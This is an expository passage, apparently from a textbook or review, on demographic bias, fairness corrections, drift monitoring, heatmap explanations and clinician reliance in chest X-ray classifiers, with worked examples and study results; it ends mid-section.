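A network can recognise both the hospital an image came from and the patient's recorded race. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes work by Banerjee and colleagues, whose networks predicted self-reported race from several kinds of medical image, including images from outside the training data. Differences in age or tissue density did not explain these predictions. The networks could still predict race when the images were so degraded that people could not tell they were medical images. Every region of the image contributed, so covering one part would not remove the information about race.

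A network can encode patients' race even if developers did not train it to recognise race. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) froze RAD-DINO, which had learned from images without labels or reports. A linear layer on its embeddings distinguished Asian, Black and white patients with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89, and identified their sex with an AUROC of 0.997.

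### Unequal miss rates with equal skill

Researchers disagree about what causes the gaps. One possible cause is that disease is more common in some groups than in others. Suppose that 60% of older patients and 20% of younger ones have the disease, and that an image gives equally good evidence of it at any age. A well-calibrated network that can estimate age from the image will combine this evidence with the prevalence for that age, as in the earlier Bayes correction. The table shows the results if the network flags every patient whose probability of disease is above 0.5, using the two normal distributions from the earlier threshold examples.

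| Group | AUROC | Sick patients called healthy | Healthy patients flagged | Share of "healthy" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 60% sick | 0.92 | 11% | 21% | 18% |
| Younger, 20% sick | 0.92 | 38% | 5% | 9% |

The network separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both age groups, and its probabilities are correct, yet its underdiagnosis rate is 27 percentage points higher for younger patients. A "healthy" result is still more often right for younger patients because few of them are sick.

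Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues likewise found that groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. They interpret this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since random errors would raise both rates. They also found that "no finding" was more often correct for women and younger patients. Their argument rules out random noise as the only cause, but the pattern does not show that the network is worse at recognising disease in these groups.

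A group's underdiagnosis rate also depends on which diseases its patients have. In the same study, patients whom the networks wrongly cleared were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have an effusion. A group in which small nodules are common and effusions are rare would therefore have a higher underdiagnosis rate, even if the network detected each disease equally well in every group.

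### Label errors that look like missed disease

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider biased labels a likely cause. Doctors underdiagnose some diseases in women, Black patients and people with low incomes. If a radiologist overlooks a disease, the label extracted from the report is "no finding", and a network trained on such labels can learn to repeat the mistake. An audit that uses the same labels will count the repeated mistake as correct, so the true gap between groups could be larger than the measured one.

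Errors by the labelling software can have the opposite effect. Suppose a network misses 15% of sick patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones, whatever their age, and the software wrongly labels 3% of healthy patients as sick. Among 1,000 older patients, of whom 600 are sick, this adds 12 false cases, and the measured underdiagnosis rate is 16%. Among 1,000 younger patients, of whom 50 are sick, it adds about 29 false cases. The network correctly clears most of these, but each correct clearance counts as a missed diagnosis, so the measured rate is 42%.

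Errors on this scale are plausible, given that two radiologists rejected about half of the public labels they checked. Labelling software may also make more mistakes for some groups than for others, as the earlier comparison of four labellers found for patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that nobody had tested the labellers used for these datasets separately by patient group. To separate the network's errors from the labeller's, radiologists would need to read a sample of images from each group.

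### Balanced test sets

A gap in miss rates between ethnic groups can also arise because the patients in the test set differ in some other way, such as age. Suppose a network misses 30% of sick patients under 40 and 15% of older ones, regardless of ethnicity. If 40% of the sick Black patients and 20% of the sick white patients are under 40, the network will miss 21% of the sick Black patients and 18% of the sick white patients, entirely because of the difference in age.

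Gupta and colleagues resample their test set so that each group is equally represented while disease prevalence stays constant. They argue that without this step, a difference between groups might come from the data rather than the model. Resampling does not remove every difference between the groups, because patients with the same disease label may still differ in age, severity or other illnesses.

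The argument for leaving the data unbalanced is that a hospital's patients are unbalanced too. In the example, the network still misses 21% of sick Black patients, even if age explains why. Yang and colleagues studied ordinary miss rates because these correspond to errors in decisions about individual patients. They tested their models on datasets with several differences at once, as a hospital would encounter them. Balancing the data still helps to find out why the network misses the patients that the unbalanced test identifies.

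Differences in how the images were taken may also contribute. For example, a group with more bedside X-rays may have more missed diagnoses. Bedside X-rays cannot be the main explanation for the gaps of 26 and 61 points in MIMIC-CXR, because Moroianu and colleagues used only PA images, but scanners, exposure and body position can still differ between PA images.

### Group identity as a shortcut

A network might also use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut. Yang and colleagues tested this by training 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to detect effusion, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly or "no finding". They froze each network and trained a new output layer to predict the patient's group. The better this layer predicted the group, the larger the model's gap between groups tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for age in "no finding" models, 0.71 for race in effusion models, and 0.59 for sex in pneumothorax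 models.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. A correlation between models can't prove this, but the mechanism is plausible. A network that recognises a group with little disease can reduce its training loss by lowering the disease scores of everyone in that group. The well-calibrated network in the worked example does this too, so the "prevalence" and "shortcut" explanations partly describe the same process. Whether lowering the scores is acceptable depends on why the prevalence differs. Doctors take age into account because many diseases become more common with age. A difference between ethnic groups in one hospital's archive may instead reflect who was referred for an X-ray, and may not exist elsewhere.

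Gupta and colleagues found no link between how strongly a model encodes race and how unequally it performs. They compared three ways of adapting the frozen RAD-DINO encoder to detect eight findings: a linear layer, a small additional network, and attention pooling, which combines details from several of the encoder's layers. Attention pooling gave the highest AUROC for every finding, for example 0.940 for pneumothorax compared with 0.886 for the linear layer. It also encoded race most strongly, but it reduced performance differences between ethnic groups for some findings, such as lung lesions, and increased them for others, such as pneumonia. Pooling only early layers gave the weakest encoding of race but some of the largest performance differences.

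The two studies can both be right because Yang and colleagues compared miss rates at a threshold, while Gupta and colleagues compared AUROCs. If a network subtracts the same amount from every Black patient's score, it will miss more disease in Black patients without changing the AUROC among them. Comparing AUROCs would therefore not reveal the shortcut that Yang and colleagues describe. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that relying on AUROC alone is a limitation.

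### Age and sex in CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest

Rafferty and Rajan compared age and sex groups using their DenseNet-161 networks, each tested on held-out images from its own training dataset. The results are averages over six labels.

| Dataset and group | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, women | 0.798 | 0.783 | 0.570 |
| CheXpert, men | 0.853 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
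| ChestX-ray14, women | 0.901 | 0.812 | 0.680 |
| ChestX-ray14, men | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.776 |
| PadChest, women | 0.913 | 0.792 | 0.680 |
| PadChest, men | 0.958 | 0.746 | 0.794 |
| CheXpert, under 40 | 0.597 | 0.784 | 0.270 |
| CheXpert, 40–64 | 0.883 | 0.912 | 0.733 |
| CheXpert, 65 and over | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.488 |
| ChestX-ray14, under 40 | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.209 |
| ChestX-ray14, 40–64 | 0.938 | 0.895 | 0.724 |
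| ChestX-ray14, 65 and over | 0.612 | 0.921 | 0.103 |
| PadChest, under 40 | 0.682 | 0.772 | 0.289 |
| PadChest, 40–64 | 0.966 | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| PadChest, 65 and over | 0.824 | 0.781 | 0.683 |

AUROC was lower for women in all three datasets, but this did not always mean more missed disease. In CheXpert and PadChest, sensitivity was higher for women than for men, and the main problem was false alarms. Only in ChestX-ray14 were both sensitivity and specificity lower for women. (One of the six labels is "no finding", for which sensitivity measures how often the network recognises a healthy patient, so these averages are not pure miss rates.)

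In ChestX-ray14, the oldest patients had a lower AUROC (0.612) than patients under 40, although Rafferty and Rajan write that patients under 40 had the worst results in every dataset. They attribute the differences between groups to some groups having too few training images. This could explain the results for the youngest patients in PadChest, who make up 6% of its images, but not the other PadChest results. Women make up 53% of that dataset but had a lower AUROC than men, and patients over 65 make up 63% but had a lower AUROC than patients aged 40–64. More training images from a group may improve its results, but they do not guarantee equal performance.

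### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A hospital could reduce a gap in miss rates by using a different threshold for each group. In the worked example, flagging younger patients above a probability of 20% and older patients above 60% would give both groups a miss rate of 16%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 patients in each group.

| Group | Missed cases, one threshold | Missed cases, separate thresholds | False alarms, one threshold | False alarms, separate thresholds |
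|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 69 | 95 | 85 | 63 |
| Younger | 76 | 32 | 36 | 127 |

The software would now flag a younger patient with a 25% risk of disease but not an older one with a 55% risk, which is hard to justify if a missed diagnosis would harm both equally. The hospital could instead lower only the younger group's threshold, to about 14%, which would give both groups a miss rate of 11%. Neither group's miss rate would rise, but false alarms among younger patients would increase from 36 to 170.

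Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also object that the number of thresholds grows quickly. Their MIMIC-CXR data has two sexes, five age ranges, six ethnic categories and three types of insurance, which make 180 combinations. With 14 labels, that would require 2,520 thresholds, many based on only a few patients. They also point out that people do not always record their ethnicity consistently.

Another objection applies when the network is less accurate on some groups' images. Separate thresholds can equalise both sensitivity and specificity only at a point where the groups' ROC curves cross. If one group's curve is higher everywhere, equalising both rates requires worsening that group's results, for example by randomly changing some of the network's outputs. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that this is ethical in medicine.

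### Fairness corrections at another hospital

Developers can also try to reduce gaps between groups during training. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with several methods for doing this. Some gave more weight to patients from groups that were under-represented or had poor results. Others used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the embedding, and the main network is trained to produce embeddings that make the group hard to predict.

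These correction methods worked well on held-out patients from the training hospital. With ordinary training, the miss rate for cardiomegaly differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. The best corrected models closed this gap with almost no loss of AUROC. But models with smaller error-rate gaps for "no finding" tended to have larger calibration gaps between groups, and lower average precision and F1. For age, the correlation between the error-rate gap and the calibration gap was −0.85. Such a conflict is unavoidable when prevalence differs between groups, because a model cannot in general have both equal error rates and equal calibration across them.

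Yang and colleagues then tested the models on other datasets. A model with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a relatively high one elsewhere, but a small gap in Boston did not reliably predict a small gap at another hospital. For 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic, they measured the correlation between the models' gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere. In five, the correlation was negative, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, it was positive but weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

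The evidence on race is limited because only two of the datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, record it. Stanford was therefore the only outside hospital where the researchers could test whether a gap between racial groups had changed.

Among the models compared, those that encoded the least information about patients' groups often had the smallest gaps between groups at new hospitals. The other models may have learned how common disease was in each group in Boston, and those differences may not hold elsewhere. But a hospital can't rely on this pattern without a local test, especially since Gupta and colleagues found that weak encoding of race did not ensure equal AUROCs.

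### Training on synthetic X-rays

If a group has too few images, developers can generate more. Moroianu and colleagues built RoentGen-v2, a diffusion model that creates an X-ray from a text prompt giving the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and findings. They trained it on about 68,000 PA images from MIMIC-CXR and the accompanying reports. They paired the text of each report with every combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups, and generated an image for each pairing. After software removed images whose apparent age, sex or race did not match the prompt, 565,154 remained.

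The researchers trained a classifier on these synthetic images, then fine-tuned it on about 66,000 real ones. The table compares its underdiagnosis gaps with those of a network that learned to detect disease only from the real images.

| Test data and groups | Gap, real images only | Gap, synthetic then real | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and ethnicity | 0.260 | 0.210 | 19.2% |
| CheXpert, sex and ethnicity | 0.123 | 0.099 | 19.5% |
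| MIMIC-CXR, sex and age | 0.614 | 0.519 | 15.5% |
| CheXpert, sex and age | 0.434 | 0.346 | 20.3% |
| ChestX-ray14, sex and age | 0.349 | 0.269 | 22.9% |
| PadChest, sex and age | 0.603 | 0.490 | 18.7% |

The gap between the best and worst patient groups fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 19.3%, and three of the four datasets came from hospitals outside the training data. AUROC also rose on all four datasets, such as from 0.661 to 0.726 on ChestX-ray14. The fairness corrections did not do as well at new hospitals. The size of the reduction in the gap is less certain, because the confidence intervals for the two networks' gaps overlap in four of the six comparisons. The remaining gaps are also large, including one of 49 points in PadChest.

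Other measures of fairness improved less consistently. The difference in AUROC between the best and worst groups by sex and ethnicity stayed at 0.149 on MIMIC-CXR. On PadChest, the difference between groups by sex and age rose from 0.295 to 0.315.

Large age gaps may have remained because of how the synthetic images were made. The prompts paired each report with every sex and ethnicity, which weakened any link between these characteristics and disease. But they kept age within five years of the real patient's, so older patients still had more disease. Synthetic images also cannot supply variety that the original data lacked. For example, the generator that produced all 97,903 synthetic images of Asian patients was trained on only 2,452 real ones.

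### Rare findings at a fixed threshold

Gaps between patient groups can be harder to detect when the disease is rare. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined the rarest findings in MIMIC-CXR and VinDr-CXR. They first set the threshold for each finding by F1 score. They then lowered the thresholds for the rare findings to maximize sensitivity in the worst-affected group, while requiring at least 5% of flags to be correct. Each finding had one threshold for all patients, so a hospital could use it without knowing a patient's ethnicity or insurance.

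The table shows the average miss rates for 13 rare findings in MIMIC-CXR. Both sets of results come from the same network, with only the thresholds changed.

| Patients | Miss rate, F1 thresholds | Miss rate, lower thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Worst group by sex | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| Worst group by age | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Worst group by race | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Worst group by insurance | 90.2% | 81.9% |

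Lower thresholds reduced missed diagnoses in every patient group, but the network still missed most rare findings. The lower thresholds also increased the number of flags from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 studies. Requiring 10% of flags to be correct limited them to 7.1 per 100 studies, but the overall miss rate was still 81.1%.

In VinDr-CXR, lower thresholds reduced the average miss rate for five rare findings from 47% to 27%, but raised the number of flags from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 studies. The test set had 1,500 images and 56 positive labels for these findings, so at least 90% of the roughly 580 flags must have been wrong. Much of the improvement came from calcification, where missed cases fell from 17 to 3 of 19.

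Each patient group had even fewer cases. Only 49% of the VinDr-CXR test images had usable information about sex, and only 31% included an age. Pham and colleagues report that many combinations of finding and group had five or fewer cases. Their results show that the choice of threshold can change which patients are missed, but they do not establish how large the differences between groups are for any one rare disease.

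### Why small groups are hard to audit

Suppose a hospital has 20 patients from a small ethnic group with a pneumothorax, and the network misses four. The miss rate is 20%, but the uncertainty is large. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion p measured in n patients, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 8% to 42%. If the miss rate for everyone else is 10%, the group's true rate could be slightly lower or four times as high. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore give little reassurance.

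A hospital would need about 200 sick patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 10% and 20%. If 2% of patients have the disease, it would need 10,000 patients per group. A hospital can collect images over several years or combine results with other hospitals, but the smallest groups may still have too few sick patients.

Chance alone produces a gap between the best and worst of many small groups. If eight groups with 50 sick patients each all had a true miss rate of 20%, their highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 16 percentage points on average. Chance may explain some of the 26-point gap between the eight groups by sex and ethnicity in MIMIC-CXR, since that test set had only 7,584 images. An audit is easier to interpret if auditors choose a few comparisons in advance and report the number of sick patients in each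 group.

### Missing subgroup results for commercial products

Hospitals often cannot find out how a product they buy performs in different patient groups. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Although 392 studies gave the number of patients by sex, age or ethnicity, only 83 reported the product's performance in any of these groups, and six of those did not say how many patients the groups contained. Chest X-ray studies did better than most, but only 24 of 79 reported performance by group. Across all types of imaging, only nine studies reported performance by race or ethnicity.

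Newer studies were not clearly more likely to include such results. The estimated odds rose 4% per year, but the confidence interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Walston and colleagues also found no significant link between manufacturer sponsorship and the inclusion of these results.

Average sensitivity can be much higher than sensitivity in some patient groups. For example, the reported sensitivities of Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial chest X-ray product, averaged 84%. If women made up 47% of the sick patients and every missed patient were a woman, sensitivity among women would be 66%. For a group that made up 14% of the sick patients, sensitivity could be zero without changing the average. These are mathematical limits, not estimates of how the product performs.

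Regulatory documents do not always report performance by patient group. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 products approved in Japan and found none with performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity. Three had separate results by equipment manufacturer, including a lung nodule detector whose sensitivity ranged from 65% on GE machines to 69% on Canon machines.

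## Detecting errors while the model is running

A hospital can measure a classifier's accuracy on labelled images before using it. Once the classifier is in use, new X-rays arrive without labels, and a wrong output can look as confident as a correct one. When Chapagai and colleagues applied their NIH thresholds at three sites, 47% to 66% of flags were false, depending on the network and the hospital. They mainly wanted to find out whether anything the software produces could identify those false flags. A hospital can also screen out unsuitable images before the classifier scores them, and watch for changes across all its patients.

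### Confidence in a single prediction

A simple measure of confidence is the margin, the distance between the score and the threshold in logits. If p is the network's probability and t is the threshold,

margin = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[t / (1 − t)].

A positive margin produces a flag. With a threshold of 0.2, a probability of 0.6 gives a margin of 1.8 and a probability of 0.25 gives a margin of 0.3. The second flag is more likely to be wrong because its margin is smaller.

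To test this, Chapagai and colleagues calculated an AUROC for error detection, the probability that a random correct decision has a larger absolute margin than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 would be chance. For flags, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.69 at all three sites. For findings that the networks did not flag, where an error is a missed finding, it was between 0.70 and 0.84 for the DenseNet and between 0.59 and 0.82 for the vision transformer.

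Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points. In Hanoi, the DenseNet's share of false flags fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. By those figures, the rule would remove 412 of 656 false flags but also 168 of 504 correct ones, a third of the findings the network had detected. For any one finding, dropping the flags with small margins is the same as raising the threshold. A hospital would lose less by using the margin to decide which flags a radiologist should check most carefully.

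The margin also gives no warning when all the scores shift. If every logit is lower at a new hospital, a missed effusion falls further below the threshold, and the larger margin makes the wrong negative seem more reliable. This may be why the margin was worst at detecting missed findings at Stanford, where the DenseNet missed nearly all the oedema.

### What a heatmap adds to the score

Many products show a heatmap beside each prediction so readers can notice when a score depends on the wrong part of the image. A common method, Grad-CAM, takes the feature maps from one of the network's last layers, weights each map by how strongly it affects the finding's logit, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero.

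For a DenseNet-121, the result is the map described earlier, which rearranges the evidence in the score, except that Grad-CAM scales it and removes the negative values. Without those two changes, the map satisfies

sum of the map over all cells = number of cells × (z − b),

where z is the logit and b is the linear layer's constant for that finding. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet has 100 cells, so a logit that is 2 above b always gives a map that adds up to 200. The total tells a reader nothing that the score does not. Only the position of the heat could help.

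The heatmaps often highlighted the wrong place. Radiologists had outlined 520 findings on Stanford images, and the hottest point of the DenseNet's heatmap fell inside the outline for 57.5% of them. The figure was 38.1% for the transformer and 88.8% for other radiologists who marked the most representative point. Large findings were located correctly much more often. The DenseNet's hottest point was in the right place for 96% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5% of pleural thickenings in Hanoi.

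A heatmap could miss the exact spot and still help to identify errors if wrong flags tended to have more heat outside the chest. Chapagai and colleagues measured this with a ratio they call enrichment:

enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers.

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, enrichment is 1.5. Heat spread evenly over the image gives an enrichment of 1.

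One of three hypotheses set before the analysis was that heatmaps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. For the DenseNet, this was true of five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The transformer's heatmaps became more concentrated for some findings and less for others. Heatmaps can therefore show that something has changed, but not whether the model's decisions have become worse.

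The other two hypotheses were that false flags would have lower enrichment than correct ones, and that adding enrichment to confidence would detect more errors at new hospitals. The table gives the AUROCs for detecting false flags. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to a formula that already combined the margin with the agreement between the scores for an image and its mirror image. The researchers fitted the formula on half of the NIH test patients and tested it on the other half and at the two outside sites.

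| Network and site | Share of flags that were false | AUROC, margin | AUROC, enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 64% | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 47% | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 57% | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 65% | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 49% | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
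| Transformer, Hanoi | 63% | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was clearly informative only for the DenseNet in Hanoi, and even there the margin was more informative. Adding enrichment to the formula never helped much, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

In Hanoi, adding heatmap concentration to the formula made the DenseNet's error detection worse. The formula counted concentration against a flag because flags with more concentrated heatmaps had been slightly more likely to be wrong at the NIH. In Hanoi, such flags were more likely to be right, though this reversal is less striking because the NIH relation was so weak. Within single findings, enrichment was close to chance at telling right flags from wrong ones at both sites, with median AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.53. The pooled result depends largely on which findings the network flagged.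 Infiltration had some of the least concentrated heatmaps in Hanoi, and at least 70% of its 195 flags must have been wrong, because only 58 images showed it. A hospital would still have the same problem, since it cannot know in advance which findings the software will flag wrongly.

Refitting the formula with local labels did not improve detection of wrong flags, but it improved detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four tests outside the NIH. Chapagai and colleagues still argue that a hospital with local labels should use them to adjust its thresholds and confidence scores.

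The study tested only one automatic way of using heatmaps. A network that relies on a chest tube would have high enrichment, because the tube lies within the chest. A radiologist might notice that the heat follows the tube or lies over the wrong lung, but the study did not test how radiologists use the maps. Some flags counted as false at the NIH were probably correct, because software had extracted the labels from reports and could have made mistakes. Still, the results show that heat in a plausible place is poor evidence that a flag is right. Two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, gave broadly similar results on smaller samples.

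### Rejecting unsuitable images

A classifier scores every finding on any image it receives, even a side view, a hand or a chest with black and white reversed. X-Raydar accepts only frontal views, and open models have performed poorly on children's X-rays. A hospital therefore needs to stop unsuitable images before they reach the network.

Image files have header fields for the patient's age, the body part and the view, but people enter much of this information by hand. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* notes that errors and gaps are frequent. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) checked one header field in 22,274 images and found the view in only 56.5%. Of those, 2.9% were side views that the field would have labelled as frontal.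 A rule based on recorded age can exclude most children, but it is safer to check the view from the image itself.

Selby and colleagues built AutoQC, a free set of tools for checking the quality of chest X-rays. They used five datasets containing 21,862 X-rays, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries, and kept three of the datasets for testing. AutoQC first reduces differences in contrast between X-rays from different manufacturers' machines. It also detects and corrects reversed greyscale, according to the trade article *Enhancing Chest Radiograph Quality Control with Automation*. Later steps remove text, crop empty borders, check the image's proportions and rate its quality. At each of four stages, the software can mark an image for review or exclusion.

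The text remover worked completely on 88.5% of images, and another 8.9% had no text to remove. In about 0.5%, it misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as text and painted over part of the lungs. The quality check detected only 34% of poor images, with a specificity of 96.7%. It missed scratches and missing pixels, which were common in one of the test datasets. Without those images, its sensitivity was 100%, so it detected blur and low contrast well, but a hospital could not expect this result if its own images had scratches or missing pixels.

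Cleaning an image can also make a classifier less accurate. Selby and colleagues trained networks to recognise the type of frontal view, some on original images and some on images without text. The network trained on the originals did significantly worse on test images with the text removed, presumably because it had learned to use the markers. A hospital that puts a text remover in front of a downloaded classifier should therefore repeat its accuracy tests with the remover switched on. AutoQC took about 17 seconds per image on a system with 100 processors. Its developers designed it mainly for cleaning research datasets and have not yet shown how much it helps in a working hospital.

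Another approach looks for unusual images without defining the defects in advance. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring service on stored X-rays from two NHS trusts, using two commercial chest X-ray products. Several of them work for Newton's Tree, the company whose platform runs the service. They converted each image to an embedding with RAD-DINO, reduced it to 27 numbers and calculated

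T² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the image's 27 numbers, μ is their average over all images and S is their covariance matrix. T² is large when an image lies far from the average, allowing for how much the images normally vary in each direction.

At one trust, 78 of 898 images exceeded the limit. Luis and colleagues based the limit on the 90th percentile of T², so it would flag roughly one image in ten even in a perfect collection. They report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, such as poor positioning, devices or artefacts, but their breakdown covers 66 images, which would be 85%. Either percentage is hard to interpret, because they planned to include about 400 images with visible artefacts at each trust and do not report how many of the unflagged images had problems. A hospital would need that figure to judge whether the flagged images were any worse than the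 rest.

### How a drift alarm works

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the patients, the images or the classifier's outputs. A hospital may buy a new X-ray machine, for example, or start receiving patients from another clinic. Monitoring software compares recent images with a reference set from a period when the hospital knew how accurate the classifier was. It can compare the classifier's scores or the embeddings that describe the images.

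Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used a permutation test. They took 200 reference images and 200 recent ones and measured the distance between the two groups' average embeddings, after a transformation that also makes differences in spread and shape visible. They then shuffled all 400 images into two random groups and measured the distance again, 999 times. If b of the shuffled distances were at least as large as the original,

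p-value = (1 + b) / 1,000.

A p-value below 0.05 triggered an alarm. When nothing had changed, the test raised one or two false alarms in 30 attempts.

FAMOS instead tracks the software's findings one patient at a time. For each finding, a formula fitted to earlier patients predicts the probability p of a positive output from the patient's age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, the monitor keeps a running total and adds

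- ln[2 / (1 + p)] after a positive output
- ln[1 / (1 + p)] after a negative output.

A risk-adjusted cumulative sum (CUSUM) keeps a running total based on the model's outputs. If the expected probability of a positive output, p, is 0.10, a positive output adds 0.60 to the total and a negative one subtracts 0.10. The total tends to fall while 10% of outputs are positive and to rise if the odds double, which makes about 18% positive. For each finding, Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs without drift and set the alarm limit so that about 5% of the runs crossed it. A second chart is used to detect a halving of the odds.

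The charts raised three alarms for one product and one for the other. These alarms may have been false, because Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts. For example, two products with 20 findings each would need 80 charts, which would produce about four false alarms by chance. The results come from only one trust, because the platform deleted the other trust's monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers extracted it.

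FAMOS also recorded how often readers accepted the software's output. At one trust, the odds of acceptance rose by about 8% with each reading session. The readers may have learned to judge the software better, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Correct diagnoses are needed to distinguish between these explanations.

### Why smaller hospitals may detect drift late

Small changes take many images to detect. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues studied 239,235 X-rays from three hospital sites in Ontario (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024). In one experiment, they drew part of the recent sample only from male patients to increase the share of men. With 500 images in each group, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 only when 40% of the recent sample was drawn this way. If half the patients were men to begin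 with, that would raise their share to 70%. The Munich clinic that took 15,786 upright chest X-rays in 2018 would need about three months to collect 4,000.

The monitor's sensitivity also depended on which patients became more common. With 4,000 images, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but did not detect an increase in those over 65 until it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

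### When an alarm does not mean lower accuracy

The arrival of COVID-19 in Ontario set off Kore and colleagues' drift monitor after a delay, while their classifier's average AUROC barely changed. The stable AUROC does not prove that the classifier performed well on COVID-19 cases, because the 14 findings it averaged did not include COVID-19, and it was calculated from labels that software extracted from the reports.

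Badea and colleagues showed more directly that a genuine change in the embeddings can be harmless. They used two TorchXRayVision DenseNets, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. From an embedding h, each network's linear layer calculates Wh + b, where W contains the weights for 18 outputs. The researchers added a change δ for which Wδ = 0, so that

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b.

All 18 outputs stayed the same, apart from tiny rounding errors. The embedding monitor still raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor that tracked five of the outputs raised none.

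No real image change has exactly this effect, so they also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, using different amounts of blur, brightness, rotation and other distortions. The embedding monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. About 87% of the typical change in the embeddings, measured by squared size, was in directions that could not affect the five outputs.

The output monitor's measure, the change in the average probability, was the best predictor of how much the probabilities' mean squared error would increase. An embedding measure was the best predictor of a fall in AUROC, for which the change in the average probability did worse than assuming the average fall seen with other distortions. The distortions were artificial, and both networks had AUROCs (0.733 and 0.714) below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set before the experiment. Seven of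 the 18 outputs, including nodule, mass and hernia, also had weights so close to zero that their scores never changed, which means a monitor of those outputs would never raise an alarm.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

A hospital that receives an alarm needs to know what changed, because the wrong correction can make the scores worse. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to distinguish changes in prevalence from changes in the images without needing new labels. The software estimates the new prevalence from the classifier's scores, then resamples the reference images to match it. If the embeddings of the resampled and new images no longer differ, the software attributes the alarm to prevalence. If they still differ, the images must have changed, and a further test of the scores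 determines whether prevalence also changed.

The method needs both scores and embeddings because they detect different changes. Scores were better at detecting changes in prevalence, but on chest X-rays they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of men and women. On mammograms, with 250 new examinations, scores detected 25% of scanner changes, while most kinds of embedding detected at least 80%.

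The prevalence estimate relies on the model's scores, so if a new X-ray machine lowers every score, the estimate can still fall when prevalence hasn't. The difference in embeddings should at least show that the images have changed.

### Checking a random sample

A hospital needs correct diagnoses to tell whether the software's accuracy has fallen. Where radiologists read every image, the hospital can compare their reports with the software's output. It can't do this for X-rays that the software reports as normal without a radiologist's review. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a UK review, suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of these X-rays.

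The sample of cleared images that radiologists check has to be fairly large. If they read 300 and find no missed disease, the true share with missed disease could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At a hospital where the software cleared 10,000 images a year, that would be up to 100 patients.

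## Clinicians reading with a classifier's output

When a hospital uses a classifier, a clinician usually still reads the X-ray and decides what to report. The patient's diagnosis depends on how well the clinician reads after seeing the software's output, which a test of the software alone cannot predict. The clinician may dismiss a correct flag, accept a wrong one, or look less carefully when the software flags nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, defines automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information.

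Suppose the software flags a share s of the images that show a finding. If the clinician reports the finding in a share a of those flagged images and in a share b of the images the software missed, then

combined sensitivity = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

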